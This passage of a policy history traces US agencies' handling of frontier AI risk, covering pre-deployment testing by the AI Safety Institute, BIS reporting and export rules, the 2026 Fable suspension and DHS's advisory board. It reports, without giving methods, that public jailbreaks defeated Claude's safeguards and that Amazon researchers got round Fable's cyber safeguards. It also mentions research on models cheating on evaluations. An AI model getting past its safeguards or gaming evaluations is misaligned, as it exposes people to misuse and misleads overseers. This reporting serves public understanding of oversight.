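The Institute first used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. On 24 October, Biden signed NSM-25, instructing the Institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models. The Institute had therefore finished its first pre-deployment test before the president instructed it to do one, though its leaders may well have expected the memorandum, since officials had been drafting it for months.

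The American and British institutes ran separate tests and compared results. Their tests of Claude covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. In December they published results from similar tests of OpenAI's o1, which did not cover safeguards. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helped the Institute with the cyber tests of o1. The National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security supplied biologists.

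Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools, and the model responded with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result to the model, which then produced the next command. This continued until the model solved the task or reached the step limit.

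The main results below are from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest score among the older models the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Claude | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
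| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The third row gives an average score, where 0 means the model being worked on was no better than before and 100 means it improved as much as people had managed. The other rows give the share of tasks solved. The figure for o1 on the British apprentice tasks is uncertain because the summary page gives 36 percent, while the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 percent, level with the best rival.

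o1's 45 percent on the public hacking challenges looks like the clearest advance. These challenges come from competitions in which teams break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The Institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that count o1 solved 18 challenges and the best rival 14. On an average single attempt the gap was smaller, at 35 percent against 30.

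With only 40 challenges, the margin of error is large. The testers estimated the standard error by taking the standard deviation of the scores and dividing it by the square root of *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of tasks. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, this gives:

Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*N* − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08

The lead of 10 percentage points has an error of about 8 points. But the advance was probably real, though narrow, because both models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved everything that any rival had solved plus three cryptography problems that none of them had.

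The Institute tested the models on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude scored well below human experts on most of them, but when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the older models and also improved with tools.

The safeguard tests gave the most worrying result. The Institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and most of them worked on the version of Claude it tested. The British testers also routinely got past the model's safeguards.

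The tests did not determine whether a model could be released. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so real users could probably get more out of the models. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before release, but neither had to act on them. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

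The tests also did not directly measure loss of control, and the institutes did not list deception or escape from human control among their test areas. Their work on AI development is related to loss of control, because a model that can improve other models might speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise.

### The interagency task force

On 20 November 2024, the day after publishing the Claude results, the Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. Members included the Defense Department (with its AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (with CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure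 and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. Members were to work together on developing tests, assessing risks and red-teaming.

The task force put NSM-25 into practice, so the idea was not entirely Commerce's. But the memorandum had kept the Institute out of nuclear testing and classified cyber work, and chairing the task force gave it a place in discussions of both. Wilson told executives to be wary of joint ventures, but the Institute had good reason to ignore that advice, because it had no weapons data and few specialists, while other agencies had plenty of both. The o1 test used experts from four bodies on the task force, although NIST did not say whether the task force had arranged their help.

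TRAINS outlasted the administration that created it. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies.

### Career staff or political appointees

Most of the public evidence suggests that political appointees brought work on frontier risk to NIST. Raimondo announced the Institute, named its leaders and reportedly chose Christiano herself. NIST's existing AI work dealt with trustworthy systems in general, and the only reported reaction from its scientists to a frontier-risk specialist was hostile. A different commerce secretary might have used the same executive order only to produce the required guidelines.

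This evidence is biased toward secretaries, because they issue press releases and career scientists rarely do. Some NIST staff may have wanted the work and said so privately, but they could not have created an institute, hired its leaders from outside and announced it at an international summit.

The distinction became less clear once the new staff arrived. VentureBeat describes Christiano's post as non-political, so he did not have to leave with the president. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he was still head of AI safety in July 2026, in an office that had continued to test frontier models throughout. By then, NIST had career staff whose main job was frontier risk, because a political appointee had recruited them. Moe argued that politicians design agencies with future opponents in mind, and the hiring worked as such a design would, whether or not Raimondo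 planned it.

### What changed in June 2025

Kelly left the Institute shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and the administration did not include the Institute at an AI summit in Paris. In February, news emerged of reported plans for mass layoffs at the Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, condemned them in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute*, but its reaction doesn't show that the layoffs took place.

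At the end of May, officials planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. The following week, Lutnick instead announced the name CAISI, without the word "safety". He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security".

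The work changed less than the language used to describe it, and FedScoop judged CAISI's main role "more or less the same". Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples included the cyber and biological dangers that the Institute had already been testing for.

Lutnick left out autonomous behaviour, and may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude it, since nobody could then point to an AI system that had escaped human control and caused a disaster. Some related work survived. In late 2026, the body's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, featured a research post about models cheating on evaluations. Lutnick's list also left out the authentication of AI-generated content, which was part of the Institute's original scope.

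NIST had little visible part in the decision. A week later, its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told an advisory committee about the change in slides that closely followed Lutnick's announcement and credited Lutnick and Trump. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) also lists seven other NIST leaders in new posts, six of them acting. With so many temporary leaders, NIST was badly placed to argue with a cabinet secretary.

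### Chinese models

Lutnick also told CAISI to evaluate the AI systems of foreign adversaries, a task the founding announcement had not emphasised. CAISI was to compare their abilities with those of American systems and track how widely people were adopting the foreign systems. It was also to look for security flaws, foreign influence, and "backdoors", which are hidden features that let an outsider control or misuse a system.

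In 2025 CAISI evaluated several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST lists further evaluations in 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. CAISI had no agreement giving it early access to these models, so unlike Claude and o1, it could test them only after their release. It could warn American users about problems in a model, but could not get the developer to fix them before release.

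Comparing foreign and American AI suited NIST's official mission better than searching for dangers in American products, because it helps American industry compete. No American company was likely to complain about a critical report on DeepSeek. The work also gave an administration that disliked the term "AI safety" a reason to keep the Institute's technical staff. But Lutnick assigned it, and there is no sign that NIST had asked for it.

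### More agreements, fewer directors

CAISI expanded its testing in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The public therefore could not see most of its work. Later that month, Commerce removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, Transformer found.

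CAISI struggled to keep a director during the same period. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him after four days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Someone in Commerce had again chosen a frontier AI specialist, as Raimondo had in 2024, and the removal was one of the few public signs that the department and the White House wanted different things.

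Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. In Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official says the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

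CAISI's greater access to models did not give it much influence. In 2026, Commerce blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. It also notes that the companies' safety reports on Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That could reflect CAISI's secrecy as well as its smaller staff.

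### A small budget and a bill to make it permanent

In January 2026 Congress again provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the same ceiling as in 2024, along with $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement overall. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That gave it about $15 million for the year.

Comparisons with Britain depend on whether they include the loan. Transformer includes it and reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, excludes it and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Both figures imply that Britain was spending roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

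Some senior people in the executive branch and Congress wanted CAISI to have more resources. FedScoop's coverage page *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers in January that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and that Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year. These supporters had not yet secured an appropriation for it.

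Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the body in law, making it harder for a future administration to abolish. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and limit how many technical experts the body could hire under a special provision. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Authorisation would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

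The bill also calls for a study of whether the body should leave NIST. It could become a separate agency within Commerce. Two people familiar with the committee's discussions told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Department of War, because they saw a conflict between Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth and finding dangers in the economy's most valuable new products. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had separately drafted a wider bill that would take the body out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models.

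### A new name and an informal line to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, and its list of tasks stayed almost word for word the same, with "AI" changed to "SI".

In a November Associated Press article, two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Formally, the staff still worked for Raman at NIST.

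The Associated Press also said the body had stopped publishing its research. In June, according to Transformer, the administration had stopped it from releasing its model assessments. But the body still published some other work. NIST's list for late 2026 includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, with comments open until February 2027, and practices for handling incidents during model training and testing.

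Critics of the new arrangement feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others thought that working more closely with the president's staff could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in the year give some support to both views. The White House had overruled the department on who ran CAISI, in the case of Burns, and CAISI's tests had carried little weight in the decision on Anthropic's models, when other people had the president's attention.

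## Commerce's export-control bureau and compulsory reporting on large models

The Institute could test a model before its release only if the developer agreed. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can give companies orders and punish those that disobey. It decides which American goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence to be exported, mainly "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

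BIS also surveys industries that matter to national defence, and companies must answer. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the bureau surveyed the AI industry as early as 1994. Before 2023, the bureau's core work was keeping technology away from adversaries and checking what American industry could supply, neither of which involved judging whether a product was safe for the public.

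### The reporting rule of September 2024

Biden's order left Commerce to decide which of its bureaus would collect developers' reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was the obvious choice because it already held Commerce's powers to gather information under the Defense Production Act. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as building large AI models or planning to. In September it proposed a rule that would require regular reports with no end date (Federal Register, 2024).

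The bureau relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand information needed to administer the law, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. It therefore had to connect frontier models with defence, and argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use models to develop weapons.

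A company would have to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic
- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

Reporting would work as follows:

1. The company would email BIS every quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July or October.
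2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. The company would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions, or 14 days to complete an unfinished response.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The questions had to cover the subjects Biden had listed, including red-team results and who held the model's weights (its parameters). BIS could also ask about other subjects. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

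Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40 percent of that speed on average during training. The size of a training run is:

Operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed used × seconds

A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it uses about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company would not have to report it. A 150-day run would use about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and cross the threshold. The cluster would be exempt in both cases, because its top speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second is a fifth of the cluster threshold.

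If the company planned in April to start the longer run in August, it would have to notify BIS by 15 April. The number of operations used in training is only a rough measure of a model's danger, and a company could stay below the threshold by training a smaller model more efficiently. BIS planned to update the thresholds and to use a separate survey, with a threshold a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological data.

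### Objections to compulsory reporting

The main legal objection was that Biden had misused an emergency law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, argued that AI was not an emergency and that indefinite reporting would put companies' secrets at risk. The bureau's past practice gave this argument some support. Companies had previously had to answer only when BIS sent a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), and its surveys had usually led to a single study of an industry.

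Bullock thinks the rule was lawful. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and homeland security, and it doesn't require a survey to end. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. His is the stronger argument on the wording of the law, although a judge might still have hesitated over a permanent survey. The companies with the best standing to sue didn't seem interested in suing.

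Anthropic and OpenAI accepted compulsory reporting in principle but asked for changes. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year, with more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standard questions limited to national security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, thought the rule was too weak. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), it asked for fuller safety reports, a confidential channel for AI company employees, and a register of large collections of chips.

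Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Bullock had predicted that reporting would survive unless a new administration dropped it. An older executive order still gave Commerce the power to collect reports. BIS could have continued with occasional surveys of AI developers, but there is no public sign that it did. This suggests that the bureau, or at least its new leaders, saw the reporting as Biden's project.

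### Export controls on model weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS announced a much larger rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided the world into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. The most trusted countries could buy chips without a licence. Most others faced purchase limits, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with the US government. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, faced the strictest controls.

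The rule also introduced the first American restrictions on exporting model weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and may be able to remove its safeguards. BIS applied the control to certain advanced models whose weights the developer had kept private, again using training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. A company could still offer a dangerous model to the American public, because the control restricted only who could receive the weights.

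The rule restricting exports of model weights is better evidence that BIS claimed responsibility than the reporting rule is, because Biden's 2023 order had not told Commerce to restrict those exports. But BIS is unlikely to have sorted most of the world's countries into tiers without the White House's approval, and the public record does not show who first proposed the control on weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had still not removed it from the federal regulations by mid-2026. In March 2026 the administration also withdrew a planned replacement. A former official quoted by Reuters thought the second withdrawal reflected disagreements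 within the administration (Freifeld 2026). BIS therefore had no working rule on frontier models when Commerce wanted to restrict two of them.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Selected organisations received Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a call with White House officials on 11 June. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

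The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. The talks failed, and shortly after 5 pm Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

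Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally requires. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

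For the order to be lawful, using a model over the internet had to count as an export. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which implies that the bureau lacked it.

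Commerce's best reply may be that foreign laboratories can gain some of Fable's abilities without its weights by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though an engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. The regulation on military intelligence is also a poor basis for Lutnick's order, because it covers only particular countries and the order applied to Canadians too. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority.

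The government cited national security and the risk that hostile users could get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger. The company later reported that every other model it tried could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

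On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce's use of a compulsory power also led Anthropic to strengthen its commitment to voluntary testing, by promising the government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

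### Did the bureau want this role?

Under Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its work on frontier AI as an extension of what it already did. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its head, Alan Estevez, said the reporting would build on its "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". A colleague spoke more ambitiously of a system for identifying new abilities at the frontier of AI research. BIS seems to have been willing to take on the reporting Biden ordered, and it gave itself room to ask more questions than his order required. But the work stopped when he left office.

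The decision to restrict Anthropic's models appears to have come from above the bureau. Lutnick signed the letter, and Bessent had received Amazon's warning. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department decided to act, but this could mean Lutnick alone. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, does not appear in Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction or in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, though the Axios article describes Lutnick regaining influence through the affair and CAISI's director holding technical meetings in Washington.

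Kessler defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He denied that it rested on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of Commerce handled that function and named CAISI. If BIS had wanted to be responsible for frontier risk, he probably would not have pointed to another office's expertise. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter. The bureau's powers were therefore especially useful to a secretary who wanted to act within hours.

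The bureau's budget requests also suggest that it mainly wanted to expand its older work. It asked to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, enough to more than double its enforcement team. It wanted specialised engineers to support the extra cases. Its recent cases had focused on chips and high-performance computing. There is no sign of a comparable request for staff to evaluate models.

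Kessler still saw a use for the bureau's powers. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government, and a lawmaker asked Kessler what would happen if the next company refused to take part. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This was the bureau's clearest public claim to a role in frontier AI under Trump, and Kessler made it only after Lutnick had shown that the tools worked.

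## Homeland Security and its AI Safety and Security Board

Biden's EO 14110 gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) more of its main security tasks than any other department, but DHS's work on AI risk consisted almost entirely of advice. Unlike Commerce's export-control bureau, DHS could not order an AI company to restrict a model.

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by joining agencies with very different missions. The Coast Guard patrols American waters, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to disasters, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services handles applications for residence and citizenship. Two other parts of the department did most of its work on AI risk. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps companies protect critical infrastructure, and the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction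 Office works on CBRN threats. The AI Safety and Security Board, an outside body, advised Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas.

The department has so many missions that it lacks a single "essence" of the kind Halperin described. Under his theory, we would expect each part of the department to treat AI as a new version of the problem it already worked on.

Much of the department's ambition concerned its own use of AI. In February 2024 it began hiring an "AI Corps" to use the technology across its missions, according to a DHS press release (2024). It planned to hire 50 experts and had received 4,000 applications by April. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes three trials of generative AI that the department ran. Immigration officers used it to practise interviewing refugees and asylum seekers, investigators to summarise reports,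 and FEMA to help communities write disaster plans. Mayorkas told a security conference in May 2024 that he wanted people to look at the department in five years and be amazed at how it was using AI.

### A board of company chiefs

Biden's order required DHS to set up the board, so the board's existence does not show that the department wanted responsibility for AI risk. Mayorkas chose the board's members and decided what it worked on, and those choices are better evidence of what the department wanted.

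Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the board on 26 April 2024. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) let the secretary appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms and dismiss them at any time. He chaired the board without a vote and chose its vice chair. The members' duties were "solely advisory", and their main purpose was to make critical infrastructure more secure in its use of AI. The notice also let them consider "emergent risks", a term it did not define, so Mayorkas had some room to ask about the dangers of frontier models more generally.

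Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of its sensitive subject. That law normally requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish records. As a result of the exemption, most of the evidence about the board comes from what Mayorkas told reporters.

Thirteen of the 22 original members ran companies, according to the list in *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* (Shepardson, 2024). Ten led technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia. The other three ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. "Corporate executives dominate," the Associated Press concluded in *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*, published by SecurityWeek. The remaining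 members included the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the president's science adviser, the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li and several civil rights leaders.

Critics immediately objected to the number of AI executives. *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." The Stack doubted that companies with billions invested in AI would recommend serious limits on its use, and noted that Mayorkas had appointed none of the academics who criticised those companies.

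In a Wall Street Journal opinion article, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that no startup had a seat on the board. They argued that large companies were using safety rules to hold back open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The firm had an interest in the argument, since it invests in startups and had met thousands that were building on such models. Meta, which released its models openly, had no seat either, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote, "We were snubbed."

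Gebru feared that the companies would weaken regulation, while the investors feared that they would strengthen it to hurt smaller rivals. Both overestimated the board's influence, because under its charter it could not make or block rules. The board still had a conflict of interest, because it was going to advise the department on what to ask of AI developers, and several of its members ran those companies.

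Mayorkas said that the executives understood the board's mission and that it was not about "business development". He told reporters that he had helped choose the members and had "no hesitation" about appointing OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*.

Mayorkas promised practical solutions instead of theory, but he gave few concrete details about what the board would do, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. When a reporter asked about AI-generated phone calls that had imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, he said the incident showed why the country needed the board. Yet he had left social media companies, which also have to deal with political fakes, off the board because he did not think they were central to its work.

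The board first met in May. The next day, in GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*, Mayorkas said members had described civil rights as inseparable from safety. He also thought the board could help align different countries' rules. His comments suggest a broad idea of AI safety, though it mostly covered discrimination, reliability and other narrower harms.

### What the framework asked for

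The board's main product was a set of voluntary guidelines for AI in critical infrastructure, which Mayorkas released on 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called them the first American AI framework specific to critical infrastructure. The guidelines divided practical tasks among five groups, whereas NIST's 2023 framework had described how any organisation might think about AI risk.

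| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Check the security of suppliers' hardware and software, test systems, and encrypt confidential data |
| AI developers | Control access to models, test them for bias, failures and security flaws, and support independent assessment of higher-risk models |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Secure existing computer systems, protect any AI they use, and tell the public about it |
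| Civil society, such as universities, non-profits and unions | Help develop standards and research ways to evaluate AI for infrastructure |
| Government bodies | Use laws and regulation to advance standards, protect people's rights, and use AI responsibly in public services |

Suppose a water company buys AI software to control how much chlorine goes into its water. Under the framework, the cloud provider would protect the data, the developer would test how the software fails, and the water company would keep attackers out and tell its customers about the system. These steps would make faulty or hacked software less likely to contaminate the water. That is a narrower harm, because engineers already had to guard against faulty and hacked control systems.

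The frontier risk is that a general-purpose model could teach people with no experience of water plants how to attack one. The framework covered this risk under attacks that use AI, one of its three categories of threats to infrastructure. The other two were attacks on AI systems and failures in how organisations design or install AI. The framework also recommended that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure or consumers.

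The framework therefore covered some of the risks from frontier models, but it added little to what the leading developers were already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives sat on the board, had agreed three months earlier to give the Institute access to new models before release. The framework was more useful to a power company or hospital buying AI for the first time, because it set out what to expect from a supplier.

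In Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024), Mayorkas said the guidelines were "descriptive and not prescriptive" because the technology was changing too quickly for detailed instructions. He also said that wide adoption could "ward off precipitous regulation", which strongly suggests that he did not want his department to regulate AI. The European Union had taken the opposite approach with its AI Act, which puts legal obligations on some AI systems used in critical infrastructure.

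The election may have affected how Mayorkas presented the framework. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and a voluntary document that companies liked had a better chance of surviving. But the department had made the board advisory long before the election. Mayorkas said all 23 members, one more than at the launch, supported the guidelines, and he expected the members to persuade others in their industries. He was confident that the framework would last, but said only that he hoped the board would.

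### A report on AI and weapons of mass destruction

The work of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was closer to frontier risk than the board's was. Congress created the office in December 2018 from older DHS offices. Its record was mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had made 18 recommendations about its work since 2018, and DHS had fully carried out nine of them by March 2024.

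Biden's order asked DHS to report on how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The office consulted the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and independent model evaluators when writing the report. The 24-page report was ready in late April 2024, but DHS did not publish it until June, according to MeriTalk.

The report warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping people plan and carry out CBRN attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the report said that publicly available AI tools could help someone learn how to make and deliver a chemical or biological weapon. The need for a laboratory remained a serious obstacle,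 but "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for remote customers, could let an attacker develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention.

The office also thought AI could make accidents more likely, because existing rules on biological and chemical research had known gaps. Developers were testing their own models for these dangers, but in different ways, as Digital Policy Alert notes. The report also described potential benefits, such as helping doctors diagnose unusual illnesses and helping officials notice an outbreak sooner.

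Its main recommendations were to:

- keep sensitive biological and chemical data out of public training data, or protect it
- oversee who can use remotely controlled laboratories
- set detailed rules for releasing the code and weights of specialised biological and chemical models
- protect model weights from theft and leaks
- restrict access to high-risk tools, such as software that works out how to make a chemical
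- create a standard framework for outside experts to evaluate and red-team models before release, and for developers to report hazards afterwards

The last of these is the department's strongest statement about frontier risk, because it applied to general-purpose models and covered both testing and what happened afterwards. Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* also lists proposals to build agreement among agencies and develop "safe harbor" measures, which protect people who report flaws.

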